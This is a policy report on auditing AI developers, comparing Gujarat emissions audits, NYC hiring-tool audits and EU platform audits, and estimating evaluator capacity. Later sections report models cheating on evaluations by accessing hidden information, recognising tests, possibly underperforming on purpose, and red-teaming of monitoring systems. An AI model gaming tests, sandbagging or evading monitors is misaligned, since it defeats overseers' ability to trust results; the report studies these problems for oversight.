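However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. An issuer that pays for a rating may share private information with the agency, which may give the agency good reason to raise the rating. AI evaluators could face the same trade-off between independence and access to information, since METR gets its unusually deep access to Anthropic by invitation.

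### The certifier that didn't have to test the implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. According to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015), more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010.

The breast implant maker PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system for EU certification (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP was insolvent. She argued that surprise visits, product tests and a proper review of PIP's business records could have exposed the fraud.

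In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general legal obligation to do any of those things, according to the law firm CMS. The court considered the purpose of the certifier's role to be protecting patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). German courts had already rejected such claims, and French courts had ruled both ways by 2015.

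PIP chose its certifier, but that may not have been the main problem. A randomly picked certifier could also have missed the silicone if it announced its visits and checked only the quality system. The case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's medical device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017).

### Does any of this apply to AI?

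AI evaluators face incentives similar to auditors'. METR's researchers have admitted that the hope of future invitations affected their judgement calls at OpenAI, even though METR takes no fee. Assigning evaluators would remove the developer's power to choose them, which refusing payment doesn't do. The Gujarat results also suggest that an evaluator's reputation isn't enough protection, because the same audit firms behaved differently depending on who had hired them.

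The back-checks are harder to copy for AI models. The dust in a chimney has a true concentration, so two competent people with the same equipment should get roughly the same number. A model's ability to help build a weapon usually can't be measured that way. One evaluator might find that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, while a second, with better tools and more time, gets 55%. In Gujarat a gap like that would suggest that the first auditor was lying, but here the first evaluator may just have been worse at drawing out what the model could do. Even if both had found 30%, they could both have missed the same ability.

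An evaluator's work is easier to check when it finds something. If it gets a model to write working malicious code, a second team can run the code, but if it reports that the model can't write any, a second team's failure to get the code is only weak evidence that the report is right.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be risky. If they earned more when a back-check agreed with their results, they would have a reason to use the most common methods and avoid unusual ones that might reveal a hidden danger. They also should not earn more for finding more failures, because they might then exaggerate.

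Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could train a model to switch off its monitoring software under certain conditions, then give it to evaluators along with ordinary models. The regulator would know what the evaluators should find, but could test them this way only on dangers it had thought of.

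Surprise visits also need adapting for AI. Under both of Gujarat's systems, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Transluce's experiment suggests that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so tests must look like ordinary use as well as come without warning to the developer.

Random assignment worked in a market with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so an assigned evaluator would soon meet the same developers again. It would also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must first learn about a complicated client, but these also give the two sides more chance to become friendly.

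The Gujarat design fits compliance audits better than model evaluations. A second auditor could establish from the logs whether a developer ran the 36 tests it promised. An overseer could also catch an evaluator that invented its results, though it would have much more trouble catching one that tested honestly but not very hard.

### Proposals to assign and fund AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for separating the developer's money from its choice of evaluator. Developers would pay a compulsory fee in advance, based on how much evaluation their models need. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses evaluators, would collect the money and pay for the work.

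Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. An allocation committee would first judge the bidders' competence and security, then compare costs, and could rotate the work among those that qualified. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick the replacement.

The administrator would pay evaluators at agreed milestones, such as the delivery of the evidence, whatever the results. The licensing body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the work at its own expense. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

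Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about payment. They want disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They say other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation.

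| | Gujarat's reform | Kalkar and colleagues' plan | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Researchers, at random | An allocation committee | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | A fund that companies must pay into | The developer, with no fee that depends on results | Not specified, but the evaluator can't depend financially on the developer |
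| Who checks the evaluator's work? | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The licensing body, for a sample of evaluations | Nobody routinely | The AI Office can review the Model Report |
| What does accuracy earn? | Higher pay in the second year | Better chances of future work | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

Neither SB 315's ban on fees that depend on results nor the EU code's ban on financial dependence stops a developer from replacing an evaluator it finds too strict. An Illinois auditor whose fee is the same whatever it reports may still worry that a harsh report will lead the developer to hire someone else next year.

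The AI Office could check evaluators' work by using its power to test models itself. But it needs specific grounds for each test, so it may not be able to pick models at random.

Kalkar and colleagues cite the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, as a precedent for compulsory pooled funding, but the fees it collects from companies fund its own work, and those companies still hire their own auditors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match because it can require a financial firm to undergo an independent review, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay.

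A voluntary fund would be easier to start than a compulsory one, but also easier to underfund. Meta put $130 million into a trust to run its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts on its platforms, but the board depends on Meta for more money. Even a compulsory fund needs protection from whoever approves its budget, as the PCAOB's recent troubles show.

Suppose such a fund had supplied the evaluator in the earlier hypothetical, who was locked out on the tenth of twenty days. The developer couldn't hire a friendlier replacement, and the evaluator wouldn't need the developer's goodwill to get its next assignment. The administrator could pay for the ten days already worked and send a second team to finish the test, but the law would also have to require the developer to let that team in.

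## When do mandated audits turn into paperwork?

Even an honest auditor whom the company neither chose nor paid can write a report that changes nothing. The company may have met the rule's formal requirements without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change, which researchers call symbolic compliance. Or the rule may have required the wrong thing. The Illinois audits of AI developers don't begin until 2028, but New York City already requires audits of hiring software, and the EU requires them of large online platforms.

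### How a rule turns into a form

In a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A company that sets up a safety department looks responsible, which helps it win customers, investors and official approval. If the department's rules get in the way of production, managers may keep the department but let staff work as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and thought organisations protected it by avoiding close inspection.

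Audits often fail to expose the gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does in practice. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, explains why. Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its internal controls, such as policies, sign-offs and records. The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever an auditor can check. An auditor can more easily verify that a hospital's staff filled in a form than that they treated the patient well, so the staff may spend more time on the form.

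In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman described how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers created anti-discrimination policies and complaint offices, and personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to comply. Judges then began to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked, so companies had helped to set the standard by which courts judged them.

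The same could happen with AI. Suppose a law requires developers to manage catastrophic risk but doesn't specify how. One developer creates a safety committee that meets before each release, and others copy it. Auditors start to check for a committee because they can easily confirm from the minutes that it met. A few years later, a judge hearing a case about a dangerous model asks whether the developer had a committee and learns that it did, though nobody has had to find out whether any of these committees ever delayed a release.

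A company's rules can fail to protect people because the company doesn't follow them or because they don't serve their aim. Of the two hypothetical Illinois developers, one skipped tests it had promised. The other ran the biology quiz it had promised, but the quiz was too easy to reveal a dangerous model. An Illinois audit would catch the skipped tests but not the inadequate quiz.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

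Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

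*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in autumn 2023. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

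An employer that commissions an audit may have good reason to hide it. A low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine for not complying, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the reports that employers did post, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues think this is consistent with selective publication, but they can't prove it.

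*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger collection, has results less favourable to employers. It covers 116 audits from 44 reports, and 53% of them contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Some employers evidently do publish unfavourable numbers, but each audit contains many ratios, so one can be low even if the tool is not consistently biased.

Many of these audits also gave little reliable information about how the tools worked. Auditors may use invented test data if there aren't enough real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Several employers using the same vendor's software appeared to have posted results from the same analysis, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from each employer.

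Missing demographic data also made the published ratios uncertain. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such worst cases for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure was 28%.

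Even a complete audit could miss bias because of the measure the city prescribed. For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the proportion of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The proportions are equal, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview, even though the employer and its auditor have followed the rule exactly. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the most common auditors under the law, so at least one major auditor knew about the problem.

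The city did little to make employers comply. It relied on complaints, but job seekers seldom knew whether an employer used a covered tool, so they were unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026). The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

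The law had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Frontier AI developers would find it harder to disappear this way. Illinois and the EU use computing power to decide which developers are covered, and Illinois adds a revenue test. The companies that meet these thresholds are few and well known, so people would notice a missing Illinois report. An audit that follows the rules but misses the danger is a more likely problem.

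### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes clear who must be audited. The European Commission designates each platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, the company must then hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to all relevant data and publish the report. If the auditor's opinion on a duty isn't positive, the auditor must recommend fixes. The company then publishes an implementation report on how it has responded, as Google did after its second audit.

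On paper, this gives auditors far more than Local Law 144 does. Yet when 19 companies published the first reports at the end of 2024, most of the auditors had done little with their access. The accounting firms Ernst & Young (EY), Deloitte and KPMG had carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

Holznagel (2025) read most of the audit reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law. EY's agreement with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. When EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of each legal duty as its criterion and added Meta's definition of any term Meta had defined. An auditor that works this way checks whether the company meets the company's own reading of the law.

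The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Facebook offered one but did not save users' choice of it, and campaigners argued that this defeated the purpose. EY did not mention the problem in its audit. Holznagel thinks this was because EY had never worked out what offering a real choice would require.

Auditors were just as cautious about algorithms, even though the law specifically expects them to have the expertise to audit them. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. EY did inspect documentation and code for YouTube's recommendations. It confirmed that the main parameters matched what YouTube had told the public, but a recommendation system can match its public description and still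 steer teenagers towards harmful videos.

Auditors also withheld opinions on the duties the Commission was investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook, saying that the Commission might hold evidence EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. KPMG took the same approach with AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, and gave no opinion on how the company assessed and reduced its risks. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

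### Did anyone act on the bad opinions?

In the second round of audit reports, published in late 2025, 19 of the 21 platforms with published results received at least one negative opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of the total, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

These percentages come from KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, which presents them as a steady improvement but acknowledges that the Commission's investigations limited the conclusions. Companies may have fixed real problems, or learned what their auditors wanted to see. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found no meaningful change between the two rounds in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate. That suggests the improvement came mostly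 from more routine duties, although the finding covers only one area of risk.

In the first round of audits, auditors gave negative opinions on specific duties at nearly every platform. Only X received any on the broad duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Auditors seem much more willing to fail a company for breaking a precise rule than for misjudging a risk.

X's auditor was the consultancy FTI, which did give opinions on duties the Commission was investigating. It reported that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and data use contributed to risk. X said it had separately assessed data-related risks but couldn't produce the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation. For the next audit it hired the accounting firm BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

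Some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors, so a change isn't always suspicious. But X changed just after receiving the harshest report, and AliExpress was the only other company of the original 19 to change after the first round.

FTI has had no more success at Pornhub. In the third round, in late 2026, it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

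The Commission has fined platforms, but it makes its own legal findings. When it fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment, it relied on test purchases by an independent organisation and on data from customs and market surveillance authorities (Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). Consumer groups had complained to the Commission about Temu in May 2024 and published test results in February 2025. A regulator learns more from buying a phone charger and testing whether it is safe than from checking whether the seller has a product safety policy.

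In November the Commission provisionally found that Temu's safety controls were ineffective. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu required test reports for only a small share of products and often didn't check the ones it did require. Unsafe products could therefore get through despite the procedure.

The Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the violations and required an independent external audit of how Temu carries it out, according to Fakti's *EC*. The Commission will then decide whether the measures have reduced the risk to consumers. This use of an audit is more promising because the auditor will have specific promises to check, and the regulator awaiting the result has already fined the company.

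### Five predictions for AI audits

If audits of AI developers follow the same course, the first few years of reports should show it. The Illinois reports will be the easiest to check because developers must publish redacted copies, probably by early 2029.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every developer passes | All the first Illinois audits, or all but one, find substantial compliance | Several find that a developer did not substantially comply |
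| Auditors check only documented procedures | Reports cite policies and records but no repeated tests | Auditors repeat some tests or question whether they were good enough |
| Evaluators reuse the same tests | Successive models face identical tests even as their abilities change | Evaluators add tests for new dangers and drop ones that no longer reveal much |
| Reports become boilerplate | Reports on different developers share most of their wording | Reports describe evidence and gaps particular to each company |
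| General audit firms lead the market | Accounting and consulting firms sign most reports | Specialist evaluators sign most reports |

The platform audits suggest that pass rates will depend on whether auditors judge each duty separately or give one overall verdict. A platform's auditor gives an opinion on each duty, so a company can fail one and pass dozens. An Illinois auditor gives a single verdict, so nearly all companies seem likely to pass, with the interesting faults appearing in the list of deviations.

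A high pass rate in the EU's Model Reports will mean little. Developers that follow the code release a model only after concluding that its risks are acceptable, so the reports on released models should all contain that conclusion. The AI Office could learn more by counting how often outside evaluators' findings led developers to make changes. The public can't do this because the reports are confidential.

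Developers' safety frameworks already make audits likely to focus on procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and didn't make clear who made the final decision. An auditor would struggle to show that a developer had broken commitments this vague.

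The same vagueness affects California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. No outside auditor has to check these filings, so for now they reveal little about whether developers keep their promises. The EU code should produce more testing, since it requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods.

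New York's experience suggests that evaluators are likely to reuse tests if developers need frequent assessments at a low price. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software they built to automate the audits that Local Law 144 requires. Automation makes sense for calculating the same ratios every year, but a frontier model may gain an ability that last year's tests don't cover.

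So far, outside evaluators have done most of their deepest work on custom projects. METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, and Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's training gives models reasons to deceive. Each project is based on a voluntary agreement that set out a particular question. An evaluator that had to assess six developers every six months would have much less time to design new tests. The EU code also encourages some reuse by letting developers keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid.

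The frameworks show less sign of boilerplate. If companies had copied one another, their scores would be closer together. A developer that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so each framework leaves out things that others include. But the scoring measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A developer could therefore raise its score a lot by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, and if regulators used such scores, many probably would.

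General audit firms dominated the platform audits but not the New York ones. Three specialists, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56% of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One likely reason is that an audit of Facebook covers dozens of legal duties and needs a large team, while a bias audit is a fairly small statistical exercise.

Illinois audits resemble the platform audits more closely, and the auditors must follow standards that accountants already use. Accounting firms may well lead the audit market while METR, Apollo and similar groups continue to test models. Anthropic's evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture suggests that large general firms want some of the testing work too.

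OpenAI may provide an earlier indication. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It will therefore need an Article 37 auditor. The audit will cover matters such as illegal content, minors and elections, so it won't replace tests for dangerous capabilities, but it will show whether an auditor is willing to give an opinion on how a chatbot behaves.

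### When is standard paperwork useful?

Supporters of audit mandates can accept much of this criticism and still argue that standard documents are worth having. Researchers can compare them, courts can use them as evidence, and mandates force some action from companies that would otherwise do nothing.

Whether people can compare audits depends on how companies publish the reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and cleaning the New York audits because the city kept no public collection. Some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. They recommend a central public collection, a machine-readable format and a version number for each tool.

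The platform reports are easier to use. KPMG (2025) found that their structures were generally consistent, and Scott and Jahangir's team built a searchable library of them. However, a standard format makes reports comparable only if auditors also define what they are checking in the same way. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of influencer advertising on eight platforms and found that the auditors rated all eight compliant, although they seemed to understand the duty differently.

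The EU's Model Reports could become the best set of comparable records for AI, but only the AI Office can compare them, and it would need enough staff to do so.

A report is useful as evidence to the extent that it commits someone to a specific fact. EY's audit of Facebook disclosed that Meta treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user in the relevant country for 24 hours. A court or regulator can decide whether that is too lenient. FTI's record that X couldn't produce an assessment it claimed to have done is similarly useful. A statement that a company has "appropriate processes" is of almost no use to a lawyer.

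Companies also know that others may use a report against them, which is probably why some New York employers hid theirs. The same incentive could apply in Illinois, where the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Suppose an audit shows that a developer knew its agents could escape their sandbox, and publishing it would raise the developer's expected lawsuit costs by $20 million. The developer couldn't skip the report unnoticed, because everyone would know it owed one. But it would have reason to redact heavily and to choose an auditor that wrote in general terms.

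An audit can also protect a careless company if judges treat it as proof of care, as Edelman found they did with anti-discrimination policies. California's SB 813 reduces this risk by making an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive, which lets the other side ask what the auditor tested.

The case for a minimum standard is strongest for developers that currently do very little. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. A law requiring both would probably change how some companies are run, even if it changed nothing at the leading developers.

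A minimum that each company sets for itself won't keep audits from turning into paperwork, but an outside standard can help, as child protection under the DSA shows. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and by the third round most platforms were comparing their processes with them. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. The guidelines aren't binding, but they gave auditors something to measure against besides the platforms' own policies.

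AI auditors lack detailed standards for most dangers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) found that New York had left auditors or standards bodies to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That freedom lets a strict auditor investigate further but also allows a lenient one to do less. If lawmakers want AI audits to meet a minimum standard, they will have to specify some of these things, such as which records an auditor must read and when it must repeat a test. They will also have to update those requirements as models change, or developers will keep passing tests that no longer measure anything important.

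## Are there enough capable evaluators for a mandate to work?

Stricter requirements for AI audits help only if enough people can meet them. There are probably enough to check whether developers keep their written promises, because accounting and consulting firms already have large staffs who check records. Far fewer people know how to find out what a frontier model can do, and the developers want to hire them too.

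### How many evaluators there are

METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that a philanthropic initiative had raised about $17 million for METR's work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that by August 2026 METR had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its staff grew from 20 in March 2024 to fewer than 50 in October 2026.

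METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes wrote in a forum post that METR has to compete directly with the labs for staff, because judging a developer's safety arguments takes up-to-date knowledge of how companies train and safeguard their models. METR has still managed to hire, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new recruits from top PhD programmes and contractors who became full-time employees.

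| Evaluator | What it tests | Scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous abilities, monitoring systems and developers' risk reports | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; about $71 million in commitments |
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people at OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | Model behaviour and the quality of developers' alignment tests | Six weeks at OpenAI, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
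| SecureBio | Biological risks | Narrow reviews for Anthropic |
| Vals AI | Performance on industry-specific tasks | About 30 staff, up from eight; a $40 million funding round |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic's safeguards and whether its models act in line with human values | Staff embedded at Anthropic, which pays for the work |

The commercial firms are growing fastest, but measuring how well a model handles a bank's paperwork takes different skills from testing whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

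Developers also hire independent experts away. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of US professors in fields such as economics and philosophy. He thinks the chance to see the technology from the inside may tempt people even more than the money.

An evaluator also needs security staff to protect unreleased models. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys and used $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks before METR noticed, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. In May a second group probed its systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. METR believes neither attack exposed sensitive information, and it has since hired a security lead. A university group of five people may not be able to afford a security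 lead.

### A rough estimate of demand

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code expected its safety chapter to apply to between five and 15 companies. Illinois has higher thresholds, so fewer companies will probably need an auditor there. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Ten developers each release three models a year that don't count as "similarly safe" under the EU code, for a total of 30 models.
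- Outsiders test each model for the four risks that every signatory must consider, which makes 120 tests.
- Each test takes three people 20 business days, or 60 evaluator-days.
- In Illinois, seven developers each need four auditors for 30 business days, or 120 evaluator-days.
- An evaluator works 220 days a year and spends half of them on tests. The rest go on developing methods, writing reports and negotiating access.

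The EU tests would take 7,200 evaluator-days a year, enough to occupy about 65 people. The Illinois audits would add 840 days, enough for about eight more people, many of whom could be accountants.

The result depends heavily on the number of releases. With five developers releasing two models each, the EU tests would need about 22 people. With 15 developers releasing four models each, they would need about 130. The assumption of 60 days per test is also uncertain. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system took about 15 working days, while Apollo's team at OpenAI will spend around 500.

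Sixty-five people is more than METR's entire staff, which includes managers and policy experts. Specialists across the field also can't easily cover for one another. An even split would put about 16 people on each risk, and a virologist can't test a model for hacking. Releases also bunch together. If five models arrived in the same month, 60 people would have to test full time that month.

By comparison, METR's *Updates* page lists eight assessments of particular developers between January and early November 2026: two pre-release evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two studies of monitoring systems. METR also did other work, including the Hugging Face investigation.

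Money is a smaller obstacle. At METR's top advertised salary, 65 evaluators would cost about $33 million a year, less than half of what METR raised in six months. Computing could cost more, $48 million a year if every test used as much as the Hugging Face investigation (about $400,000), though the EU code expects developers to supply the computing power.

Some reformers want more than the code requires. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Giving one six-person group year-round access at each of the ten developers would take 60 full-time evaluators, and adding a second group at each would bring the total to 120.

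### What can evaluators certify?

Evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. They can also find holes in a safeguard, or show that a developer's public claims don't match its internal data, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. But they can't certify that a model will behave safely once millions of people use it. Both AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science is far from good enough for that.

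The uncertainty grows as the system being tested becomes more complicated. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Moving from one model to a system of several agents adds reasons for results to vary.

The result of even a simple test depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a hacking task on each attempt. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of never seeing it succeed, and might report that the model can't do the task. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A criminal could make hundreds of attempts. Making more attempts is the easiest way to try harder, but better instructions, better tools or further training can raise the success rate itself.

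Evaluators often can't make many attempts. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they frequently share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Some said developers now give them days instead of weeks. A report that a model "could not" do something means little without the number of attempts and the tools and time the evaluators had.

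Tests also become less useful as models improve. Frontier models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores no longer show which models are stronger. Amin Karbasi, a vice-president at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the test.

Replacing an outdated test can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would need to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have meant searching for weaknesses in real people's systems.

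METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete alone doubled roughly every seven months over six years. At that rate, agents could complete tasks four times as long after about 14 months. Illinois allowed about a year and a half between signing its law and starting the audits. If legislators had written specific tests into the statute, those tests could have become too easy before the first audit. METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up.

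Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and notice when they are being evaluated. Business Standard reports that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on METR's tests by accessing hidden information. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model could also do badly on purpose. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises that possibility and describes automated monitors that look for both behaviours.

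Researchers disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, would sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce replies that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he told Krywko. Until someone solves it, a good result on a test of a model's intentions is weaker evidence than a good result on a test of its knowledge, because a model trying to deceive the evaluator would have a reason to pass the test of intentions.

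### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Another proposal, for the EU code, instead sets out access levels, which describe what a developer lets an evaluator see.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The best audits in January 2026 were at this level. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

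METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fit AAL-1, since it covered one model on terms OpenAI set. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because its members can read internal documents, question staff and look into company-wide practices. OpenAI's November agreements probably fall between the two, because each covers chosen claims or a single training run.

Nobody today has the access that AAL-4 would require. The Hugging Face investigators had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts. A law could require evaluators to describe what they relied on, but not yet to guarantee that a developer had told the truth.

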